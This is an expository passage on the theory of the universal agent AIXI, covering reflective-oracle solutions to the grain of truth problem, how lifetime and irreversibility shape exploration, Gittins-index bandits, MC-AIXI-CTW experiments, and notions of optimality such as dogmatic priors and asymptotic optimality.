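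The requirement that μ be in the class fails when two AIXIs interact. Each agent's true environment contains the other agent, whose actions no program can compute, so that environment is outside the class and the convergence theorem does not apply. The argument that physical environments are computable does not help, because an agent that computes AIXI's actions is not physically possible.

Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about one another in an endlessly repeated game. They showed that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth". This means that the prior assigns positive probability to what the others actually do. Since the players choose best responses to their beliefs, the class of strategies they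 consider must contain those best responses too.

Small classes can meet this condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each step t, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that defects only once the other player has, and then keeps defecting. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon and then to defect first, which is also a strategy in the class. If the class is extended to include tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move,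 the best response may no longer be in the class. More generally, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything in the class it considers possible.

Leike and colleagues get around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may itself query the oracle. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such borderline cases. If it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs each half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

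The class built from reflective oracles contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Such a program can also compute the mixture over this class and the best policy for each environment in it, so the class includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind. To choose between two actions worth 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may return either answer at random, but both actions are then optimal. Dominance and convergence along the actual history still hold for this class. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an algorithm can approximate these agents.

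In an extended version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The earlier paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. For those games, both papers rely on Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The 2025 paper adds the missing proof for Bayesian players in a known repeated game.

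These results repair the theory by changing the agent. AIXI as Hutter defined it still gives no weight to a world with a second AIXI in it. The repaired agents also have to consult the same oracle. Several consistent sets of mutual expectations may exist, and the shared oracle determines which one applies to all of the agents, so they have this much in common before they meet, even though they do not know their environment. Leike and colleagues point out that the agents do not learn how others would behave in situations that never arise.

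AIXI still leaves itself out of its model of the world, since it predicts percepts but treats its actions as free inputs. An obvious remedy is to let it predict both with one universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this variant and prove that failures often attributed to AIXI as a model of an agent inside its world do occur in this framework. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy, and the class of universes they consider contains the ones they inhabit.

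With this change, an agent's own action becomes evidence about the rest of the world. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because most of the code for the first agent can be reused for the second. The simplicity prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which others behave as the agent does. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that is 90% sure its opponent will make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. For AIXI, the opponent's simultaneous move can't depend on AIXI's move, so defecting always has the higher expected reward in a single round.

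Decision theorists have long disputed whether cooperating is rational here, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's. The paper sides with those who count the agent's choice as evidence of the other player's. One can accept how the paper treats the true-environment requirement and still reject that answer, but then the agent needs another way to evaluate actions that it also predicts.

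## How the remaining lifetime determines exploration

An agent that does not know its environment can sometimes get more total reward by trying actions that look worse now. Many reinforcement-learning programs use a separate rule for this, such as ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. AIXI has no such rule and tries something new only when doing so raises its expected total reward, which depends on how many steps remain.

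### What information is worth

In AIXI's formula, each later action can depend on the percepts before it, so an experiment's score accounts for how the agent would respond to each possible result. Information is therefore worth only the extra reward the agent expects from better later decisions, which is zero if no result would change them.

Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI's exploration with that of programs that receive a bonus for novelty. Such a program could watch a screen of random digits forever, because every digit is new. AIXI would watch only if it expected the digits to help it earn reward. It stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

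Suppose that a known action pays s = 0.6 at every step. An untried action pays 1 every time with probability p, and otherwise pays 0 every time, so one trial is enough to find out which. With n steps left, the known action earns ns in total. If the agent tries the other action first, it earns n with probability p. Otherwise it loses one step and returns to the known action for the remaining n − 1. The trial is worth it if

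$$pn + (1-p)(n-1)s > ns, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n > \frac{(1-p)\,s}{p\,(1-s)}.$$

| Probability p that the untried action pays | Threshold | Fewest steps left for a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 148.5 | 149 |
| 0.001 | 1,498.5 | 1,499 |

For p = 0.1, the trial has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the known action, so it sacrifices 0.5. It also gives a 10% chance of earning an extra 0.4 at every later step, which is an expected gain of 0.04 per step. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if at least thirteen steps follow it, since the expected gain is 0.52 over thirteen steps but only 0.48 over twelve.

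An agent with a lifetime of 100 steps therefore tries the action if it first becomes available at step 87, when 14 steps remain, but not if it first becomes available at step 88. Its beliefs about the action are the same in both cases. If the action is available from the start, the agent tries it immediately, because waiting would leave less time to use the result.

As in the earlier toy example with two programs, the benefit of the trial comes from reacting to its result. If p is below 0.6, an agent that had to fix all its actions in advance would never make the trial, however long it lived.

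The same calculation gives the value of a hint that tells the agent whether the untried action yields reward. With p = 0.1 and five steps left, the hint is worth 0.04 · 5 = 0.2. With 14 or more steps left, it is worth 0.54 regardless of how many remain, because the agent would try the action anyway. The hint then only saves it from a failed trial, which has a probability of 0.9 and loses 0.6 in reward.

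AIXI derives p from program lengths. If two programs fit the history, and the one that makes the untried action the better choice is b bits longer, the threshold for testing that action is $1.5 \cdot 2^b$ remaining steps. Each extra bit therefore doubles the lifetime needed. At the start of a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps, AIXI would test the action if b is at most 31.

A first trial can also be worth more because others can follow it. Suppose a lock has 1,000 equally likely codes. The right code gives a reward of 1 at every step from when it is entered, a wrong code gives 0, and a known alternative gives 0.6 per step. If the agent could test only one code, it would need at least 1,499 remaining steps to make the test worthwhile. If it can keep searching, 1,249 are enough, because each failure makes the remaining codes more likely to be right.

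How the agent weights future rewards also affects when it explores. With geometric discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces n in the formula. For p = 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.95 tries the action at any age, because 1/(1 − γ) is 20, while an agent with γ = 0.9 never does, because 1/(1 − γ) is only 10. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead never tries it either, even if it lives for a million steps.

### When a failed trial does permanent damage

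If the untried action turns out to be bad, the agent might instead receive 0 for the rest of its life, whatever it does. The trial is then worth pn, compared with 0.6n for the known action. The number of steps cancels out, so for p below 0.6 no lifetime is long enough to justify the trial. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 steps left, the expected total reward is 799.7 for a reversible trial, 600 for the known action and 500 for the irreversible trial.

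Hutter describes an extreme case in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 at every step. There are two possible environments, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward, but by then it can't use the information.

Many experiments are only partly reversible. If a failed trial costs c further steps without reward before the agent can return to the known action, the threshold is 1 + c times as high. For p = 0.1 and c = 99, it rises from 13.5 to 1,350 steps, and the agent still makes the trial if its remaining lifetime is longer than that.

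A small risk of permanent damage can also be acceptable. Suppose the untried action turns out to be rewarding with probability 0.1, ruins the agent permanently with probability 0.05, and otherwise wastes only one step. Trying it is worthwhile with more than 51 steps left. If the risk of ruin is 0.07, trying it is never worthwhile, however many steps remain. The risk must be below p(1 − s)/s, which is about 0.067 in this example.

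A longer lifetime encourages experiments whose possible harm stays fixed while their benefit grows with the number of steps left. It doesn't encourage experiments whose expected harm grows at least as fast as their expected benefit. Long-lived agents should therefore experiment more than short-lived ones when they can undo their mistakes, but their longer lifetime is no reason to risk permanent losses.

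Until AIXI has relevant experience, it has only the weights of its programs to estimate which mistakes it can undo. Those weights can make it too cautious. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior" under which the agent expects endless punishment for leaving a given policy.

### Predicting a sequence the agent cannot influence

In some environments, exploration has no value. Suppose the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence at each step and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its guesses do not affect the sequence. A wrong guess is as informative as a right one, because a reward of 0 for guessing 1 means that the bit was 0.

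Every guess therefore leaves the agent with the same knowledge and future opportunities. If AIμ assigns probability 0.7 to the next bit being 1, it guesses 1, whether one step remains or a billion. Hutter notes that maximising the next reward here also maximises the total, so the choice of m does not affect the guesses. AIμ's expected total reward is m minus its expected number of errors, and no other predictor has fewer expected errors.

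The same may be true of AIXI, but this is harder to show. AIμ knows that its task is to predict a sequence, whereas AIXI also gives weight to programs that reward guesses by other rules, such as rewarding every guess of 1 or rewarding neither guess. After an unrewarded guess of 1, AIXI therefore cannot be sure that guessing 0 would have earned a reward. One guess might then be more informative than the other, which could give AIXI a reason to experiment.

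Since ξ converges to μ along the actual history, Hutter expects AIXI to eventually behave much like an ordinary sequence predictor. He proves an error bound only for a version of AIXI that maximises the next reward, and only for deterministic computable sequences. On a sequence z, this version makes at most a constant times $2^{K(z)}$ errors.

The error bound comes from counting the programs that could mislead the agent. Each error eliminates at least one program that is no longer than the shortest correct one, up to a constant, and there are only about $2^{K(z)}$ of these. For $K(z) = 100$, the bound is about $10^{30}$ errors, which is useless for an agent that lives for $2^{32}$ (about four billion) steps.

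Solomonoff's predictor has a much better error bound. It assigns probabilities directly to the next bit, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Since the correct program has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the predictor can make at most about 100 errors. Hutter suspected that AIXI also has a bound proportional to K(z), because he could not construct a sequence on which it does worse. But he had only weak arguments for this, and he left the analysis of longer horizons as an open problem.

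### Bandits and Gittins indices

Statisticians study exploration with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player pulls one arm at each step. In the Bayesian approach, the player starts with probabilities for the possible payouts and maximises the expected total reward, as AIXI does. Hutter says the exact Bayesian solution is widely regarded as optimal, and that AIXI may count as optimal by construction in the same sense.

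The untried action above is the unknown arm of a one-armed bandit, in which the other arm has a known payout. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, recounts the solution that Bradt and colleagues found in 1956. The player computes an index for the unknown arm from its current beliefs and the number of steps left. It pulls this arm while the index is higher than the known payout, then switches to the known arm for good.

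For the untried action, the index is

$$\frac{pn}{pn + 1 - p}.$$

With p = 0.1, the index is 0.1 when one step is left, 0.61 with 14 steps left and 0.92 with 100. At the last step, the index equals the average payout because the player has no time left to use what they learn.

The same method works when one trial doesn't reveal how good an arm is. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and all values of that probability are equally likely at first. The index is 0.5 with one step left, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. A player who can get 0.6 per step from a known arm tries this arm with four steps left but not with three. If the first pull gives no reward, the player returns to the known arm.

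In 1979 John Gittins extended the index method to several unknown arms. With geometric discounting over an infinite future, the optimal player computes an index for each arm separately and pulls the arm with the highest one. This is far easier than planning for all the arms together. As Lattimore points out, the method does not carry over to AIXI's objective, because it is optimal in general only for geometric discounting. With a fixed lifetime, every pull of one arm leaves less time to benefit from the others, so their indices fall even when the player does not pull them.

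The index can still be a good approximation. Lattimore measures performance by regret, the expected reward a player loses by not always pulling the best arm. He proves that when rewards are normally distributed, the regret of a finite-horizon index strategy grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. For two arms, the exact Bayesian strategy has similar guarantees.

The Gittins index is comparable to UCB, a popular method that adds an explicit exploration bonus to each arm's average payout. UCB's bonus grows for an arm that the player leaves alone, whereas the Gittins index approaches the arm's estimated average as the last step gets closer.

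Lattimore also computed the index efficiently enough to simulate games of about 10,000 steps, in which the index strategy was competitive with leading alternatives. The exact Bayesian solution is much harder to compute. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation (2016)* compares the exact solution with the index strategy in two-armed games of up to 70 steps.

These results support AIXI's way of exploring in a setting where mistakes are especially easy to correct, because a bad pull wastes one step and every arm always remains available. The guarantees do not cover environments in which one action can ruin the rest of the lifetime.

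### MC-AIXI-CTW

Around 2010, Veness and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces AIXI's programs with prediction suffix trees, which use only recent bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) averages over all trees up to a chosen depth and gives smaller trees more weight. The agent plans by running Monte Carlo tree search on this mixture.

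The search adds each imagined percept to the history before it predicts the next one. The agent can therefore plan to gather information and then use it, as AIXI does, but only if the benefit arrives within the search horizon. This horizon was 2 to 12 steps because searching to the end of the agent's life was not feasible. In the earlier example with a known payout of 0.6, an agent that looks four steps ahead would try the unknown action only if p were above 0.27.

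Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration. At step t, the agent took a random action with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, where γ is slightly less than 1, so random actions became rarer over time. They argued that a short search is often enough once the agent knows how its environment works.

They tested the agent on small mazes and games whose rules it had to learn. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moved at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards. The table shows how much experience the agent needed for near-optimal performance and its average reward per step at that point. The last column gives the probability that the agent would then choose a random action, calculated from the published settings.

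| Domain | Search horizon | Steps of experience | Reward per step | Chance of a random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 | about 0% |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 | 78% |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 8% |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 3.97 | 60% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 0.60 | 61% |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 90% |
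| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | about 0% |

Veness and colleagues measured these rewards in separate runs of 5,000 steps with random exploration switched off. The scores show that the agent learned good models and planned well with them, but they exclude the reward it lost while learning, which AIXI's objective would count. In several domains, most of the experience came from random actions, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent explores when it relies on planning alone.

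The Tiger problem is the clearest case of an agent planning to gather information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. The expected reward of opening the door that seems safer is −6.5 after one listen and about +6.7 after two that agree. Because listening leads to a better outcome within a few steps, a short search can discover its benefit.

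In Extended Tiger, the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it opens a door. A simpler planner, which tried each first action and then simulated random actions, earned an average reward of −0.97, compared with 3.97 for the tree search. The two planners did about equally well on most other domains.

The agent matched or outperformed two competing programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account, reports that an earlier version of the agent played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million steps, while Active-LZ was still suboptimal after 100 million.

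The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues named two main limitations. The suffix trees could not handle data such as real-world images, and planned exploration was intractable for all but very short horizons.

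Later work has improved the models more clearly than the exploration. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions (2022)* lets context tree weighting use logical descriptions of the history instead of raw recent bits, which makes it easier to add background knowledge. Genewein and colleagues still consider scalable, practical algorithms elusive.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent, AIQI, that doesn't plan. It predicts its future reward directly from the history and takes a random action with a fixed probability at each step. AIQI therefore doesn't have to plan experiments, but its exploration rate doesn't depend on the remaining lifetime or the risk of permanent damage. If an agent chooses at random between two actions in 1% of steps, it has a 99.3% chance of trying a particular one within 1,000 steps, even if it never prefers that action. AIXI would never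 take the risky action in the irreversible example with p = 0.5.

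## What an agent can achieve without knowing its environment

AIXI explores only as far as its own probabilities justify, so it can miss rewards that AIμ would collect. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what "optimal" means for an agent that doesn't know μ. Researchers use the word in several senses:

- Bayes-optimal: the policy has the highest expected total reward under ξ. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition.
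- Pareto optimal: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one.
- Self-optimising: in every environment of the class, the policy's average reward per step approaches AIμ's as the lifetime grows.
- Strongly asymptotically optimal: in every environment of the class, the policy's expected future reward approaches that of the best policy from the same history.
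- Weakly asymptotically optimal: this gap goes to zero only on average over time, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes as long as they become rarer.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines the two asymptotic versions. A self-optimising policy has to match an agent that knew μ from step 1. An asymptotically optimal policy only has to match the best continuation from its own history, so irreversible mistakes do not count against it.

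### Heaven and Hell

The Heaven and Hell example from the previous section, which is Hutter's, shows that no agent can match AIμ in every environment. Call the two environments $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the two actions 0 and 1. The rewards in $\mu_i$ are then

$$r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{for all } k \le m.$$

AIμ knows i, so it earns m. A policy that starts with action 0 earns m in $\mu_0$ and nothing in $\mu_1$, and a policy that starts with action 1 does the reverse. Any fixed first action therefore earns 1 less per step than AIμ in one of the environments, however large m is. Tossing a coin for the first action gives an expected total of m/2 in both environments, half of what AIμ earns. So no policy is self-optimising for a class that contains both environments, as AIXI's class does.

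Hutter also considers a more lenient test that compares each of AIXI's actions with what AIμ would do after the same history. The wrong first action then counts as one mistake instead of m lost rewards, since AIμ couldn't do any better afterwards. He thinks this is fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. He claims, but does not prove, that AIXI's share of wrong choices goes to zero in every problem "of relevance".

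### Only One

Mistakes can also be reversible but numerous. In Hutter's Only One example, one of N actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0. An agent that doesn't know which action is rewarded can only try them in some order, and in one of the N environments it finds the rewarded action last, after N − 1 failures. With N = 1,000, it loses 999 rewards, which is nearly all the available reward in a life of 1,000 steps and 0.1% in a life of a million. Unlike in Heaven and Hell, the loss stops growing once the agent has found the right action.

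Hutter chooses rewarded actions that take about $\log_2 N$ bits to describe, so N is roughly $2^{K(\mu)}$. An error bound that depends only on K(μ) therefore cannot be much lower than $2^{K(\mu)}$. For K(μ) = 40, that is about a trillion errors, or one error per step for 256 lifetimes of $2^{32}$ steps. Hutter doesn't count this against AIXI, because every unbiased agent faces the same limit.

Early percepts can lower the bound if they contain information about μ. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ actions, and an early percept contains the first 17 bits of the correct action's 20-bit number. Only eight candidates remain, so the agent can fail at most seven more times.

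### The self-optimising theorem

Only One has a self-optimising policy, but Heaven and Hell does not. This difference determines whether a Bayesian agent can be self-optimising. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) shows that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy $\pi_\xi$ that maximises expected reward under a mixture ξ of that class.

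The proof is short. Let π be any other policy. Then

$$w(\mu)\big[V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu\big].$$

The first inequality holds because no policy beats the best one, so every term it adds is zero or positive. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value in ξ, and that value is the weighted sum of its values in the candidate environments. If π's average loss per step goes to zero in every environment, so does the right-hand side divided by m. Dividing by the constant w(μ) gives the result. In an infinite class, finitely many environments carry almost all the weight, and the others add little because rewards are bounded.

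In Only One with N = 1,000 and equal weights, trying the actions in turn loses 499.5 rewards on average, so the theorem limits the Bayesian agent's loss in any one environment to 499.5 · 1,000 = 499,500. That is about 0.0005 per step over a billion steps and about 0.5 per step over a million. The bound is very loose here, since the Bayesian agent never repeats a failed action and so loses at most 999.

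For a fixed lifetime, the theorem describes a series of agents, each built for a longer life than the one before, rather than one agent that improves with age. Hutter proves a version for discounted rewards that does describe a single improving agent. The proof divides by μ's updated weight, so this weight must stay above some positive number, and Hutter shows that it does with probability 1.

Classes with self-optimising policies include bandits, prediction and classification tasks, repeated games, environments made of independent episodes, and ergodic Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is ergodic, in Hutter's sense, if some policy keeps returning to every state. An agent can learn to do well in such an environment by acting at random for about the first $m^{2/3}$ steps of its $m$-step lifetime, estimating the transition probabilities, and then following the best policy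 for its estimates. With $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1% of the lifetime, and leaves errors of around 0.01 in the estimates, ignoring constants. With $m = 1{,}000$, it takes 10% of the lifetime and leaves errors of around 0.1.

A discounting agent can go through such an exploration phase without risking much of its remaining discounted reward only if its effective horizon grows without limit. Under quadratic weights, the next 100 steps carry half of the remaining weight at step 100 but only 1% at step 9,900. Under geometric weights with γ = 0.95, they always carry 99.4%, so 100 steps of exploration would use up nearly all the remaining weight.

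The theorem requires every environment in the agent's mixture to belong to the class in question. It shows that a Bayesian agent designed for bandits eventually plays bandits well. AIXI uses the same mixture whatever the environment, and that mixture contains Heaven and Hell, so the theorem gives AIXI no guarantee, even when the environment is a bandit.

### Pareto optimality

AIXI is Pareto optimal in its full class of environments. If another policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one, its weighted average value over the class would be higher than AIXI's. But that average is a policy's value in ξ, which AIXI already maximizes.

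Hutter's balanced version limits how much a policy can gain over AIXI in one environment by doing worse in another. Suppose a policy does worse than AIXI by 1 in a 10-bit environment, better in a 13-bit environment, and equally well in all others. The first environment has eight times the weight of the second, so the policy can gain at most 8 in the second.

In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality can rule out foolish behaviour. In Only One, an agent that tries every action twice before moving on never does better than one that tries each action once, and does worse whenever its first choice is wrong. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class.

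If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Another environment reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. Its program needs to store only the finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that always performs the same action, so Pareto optimality is no evidence that AIXI behaves well.

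### Priors that block learning

Balanced Pareto optimality does exclude most policies, but which ones it excludes depends on the weights, and so on the machine U. Leike and Hutter show how much by constructing the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier. Choose any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

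$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows π, both parts assign the same probability to every percept, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. If the agent deviates, it gets zero reward from then on with probability 1/(1 + ε). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects an average future reward above ε.

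With ε = 0.01, π could be the policy of always pulling an arm that gives a reward of 0.1, even though the arm next to it gives 1. The agent estimates that switching is worth at most 0.0099 per step, so it never switches. Its prior comes from a legitimate universal machine that can run every program of the original machine with only about seven extra bits.

A fixed lifetime makes the result stronger. Since there are only finitely many histories of up to m steps, one can choose ε so small that the agent never has a reason to deviate. Every policy, computable or not, is then AIXI's policy under some universal prior. For example, a universal prior can make an AIXI that predicts sequences get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The result does not hold for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because a threat about later rewards does not affect it.

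Leike and Hutter's indifference prior works only for finite lifetimes. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key, with one bit per step, and swaps the agent's two actions at every step where the key has a 1. All keys have the same weight, so at each step "left" is equally likely to mean left or right, and the agent can learn nothing about the next bit of the key from earlier steps. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

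Leike and Hutter acknowledge that both machines are unnatural. On the indifference machine, for example, every program is longer than m bits, which is over four billion bits for a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One can require that a short program translate to and from some reference machine, but someone still has to choose the reference. Under some universal priors, an agent that does nothing is almost the most intelligent one, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

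The problem is also more ordinary than the reply implies. Under any universal prior, some environments punish the agent for departing from its present habits, and others of similar length punish it for keeping them. Experience rules out many environments of the second kind, because the agent has kept its habits without being punished. It cannot rule out the first kind until the agent tries something else. A reasonable prior gives the first kind little weight, but the agent can only find out that the punishment would not happen by risking it.

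### Why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, his key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The title of his 2013 journal article specifies agents with computable horizon functions, meaning that a program can calculate how far ahead the agent looks at each step.

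For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 that receives a reward of 0.6 per step never tries an action with only a 0.001 chance of always giving 1. If the action does always give 1, the agent's reward per step, and therefore its average reward, stays 0.4 below the best policy's forever.

Lattimore and Hutter ask whether some other agent could do better. They prove that, for computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. (*A Model-Free Universal AI* points out the restriction to deterministic policies.) The argument has three steps, given here for γ = 0.95:

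1. In environment μ, "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. Six steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so an agent that kept going down six times in a row would keep falling well short of 1/2. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop doing so after some step T.
2. Environment ν is the same as μ until T. After that, down still pays 0 at first, but the sixth down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down. The agent never goes down six times in a row, so it sees the same percepts in ν as in μ and keeps earning at most 1/2.
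3. An agent that knew ν would accept five zeros and then receive 1 at every step, which is worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. The gap never closes.

Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to make such tests forever if they become rare enough. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that achieves it by adding bursts of exploration to an agent similar to AIXI. For example, an agent that explores for 100 steps out of every 1,000, then 100 out of every 10,000, then 100 out of every 100,000 spends 10%, then 1%, then 0.1% of its time exploring. Their policy is incomputable. No computable deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal, because one can always define an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

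For quadratic weights, even weak asymptotic optimality is impossible. At step 1,000, the steps up to 2,000 carry half of the remaining weight, so finding a hidden reward may require a test that lasts from step 1,000 to step 2,000. Suppose going down reduces the reward by δ per step. Throughout the first 500 steps of the test, the agent's value is more than δ/4 below the best possible. Those steps are a quarter of the first 2,000, so the average shortfall up to step 2,000 is more than δ/16. Longer tests later have the same effect, so the average shortfall never settles to zero. If the agent stops running such tests, it can miss a better reward forever.

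This reverses the advice for ergodic Markov environments, where a growing horizon made learning possible. There the agent needs only enough experience of a fixed set of states, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the horizon as the horizon grows. In the class of all computable environments, the testing it needs can grow as fast as the horizon.

### Agents that explore more

The impossibility proof depends on predicting which tests the agent will give up, so an agent can avoid the result by exploring at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that makes random "expeditions" to gather information. The probability of exploring goes to zero, but only as the possible expeditions become uninformative. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

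Thompson sampling also keeps exploring, because the agent sometimes draws an environment it considers unlikely. In the example with γ = 0.95, an agent that gives ν a probability of 0.001 will draw it about one time in a thousand. When it does, it will go down six times and learn whether ν is true. Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that the expected gap between Thompson sampling and the best policy goes to zero.

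An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that fits its history. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter prove that such an agent is asymptotically optimal when the class of possible environments is finite or compact. For deterministic environments, they also bound the number of steps at which the agent is far from optimal. Optimism would not work in AIXI's full class of environments without some restriction, because after any history, some environment that fits it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does next.

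Pursuing any of these guarantees can lower an agent's reward in environments with traps, which are situations the agent cannot leave and in which even the best policy earns little. In the earlier irreversible trial with p = 0.5, AIXI keeps the known reward of 0.6 per step. Thompson sampling has an even chance of trying the irreversible action at each draw, so it eventually does, and its expected long-run reward is 0.5 per step. Yet Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in both cases, because after falling into the trap it does as well as any policy could from there. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it never collects the reward of 1 where one is available.

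Lattimore and Hutter admit that an agent that walks into hell counts as optimal, and they think this is unavoidable for learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Leike and Hutter raise a related objection to BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration that Lattimore developed in 2013. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any machine U, but it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

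In the Heaven and Hell example, AIXI can be defended on the grounds that no agent could do better. That defence doesn't excuse its failure to explore, because other agents achieve what AIXI misses. A better defence is that those agents give up expected reward, as calculated with AIXI's weights, to achieve it. This is convincing if the weights are reasonable, but under a dogmatic prior it would also justify pulling the worse arm forever.

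The conflict disappears in recoverable environments, where, roughly, no early behaviour permanently lowers the reward an agent can still obtain. Leike and his co-authors showed that, under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, the total regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps. This result is closer to AIXI's objective than asymptotic optimality is, because regret counts the rewards lost while learning.

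### The model-free agent of 2026

*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a slightly weaker property for AIQI, an agent that doesn't plan. AIQI's gap to the best policy eventually stays below any chosen margin ε in every environment of the class. It is the first agent without a model of its environment proved to have this property in such a general setting.

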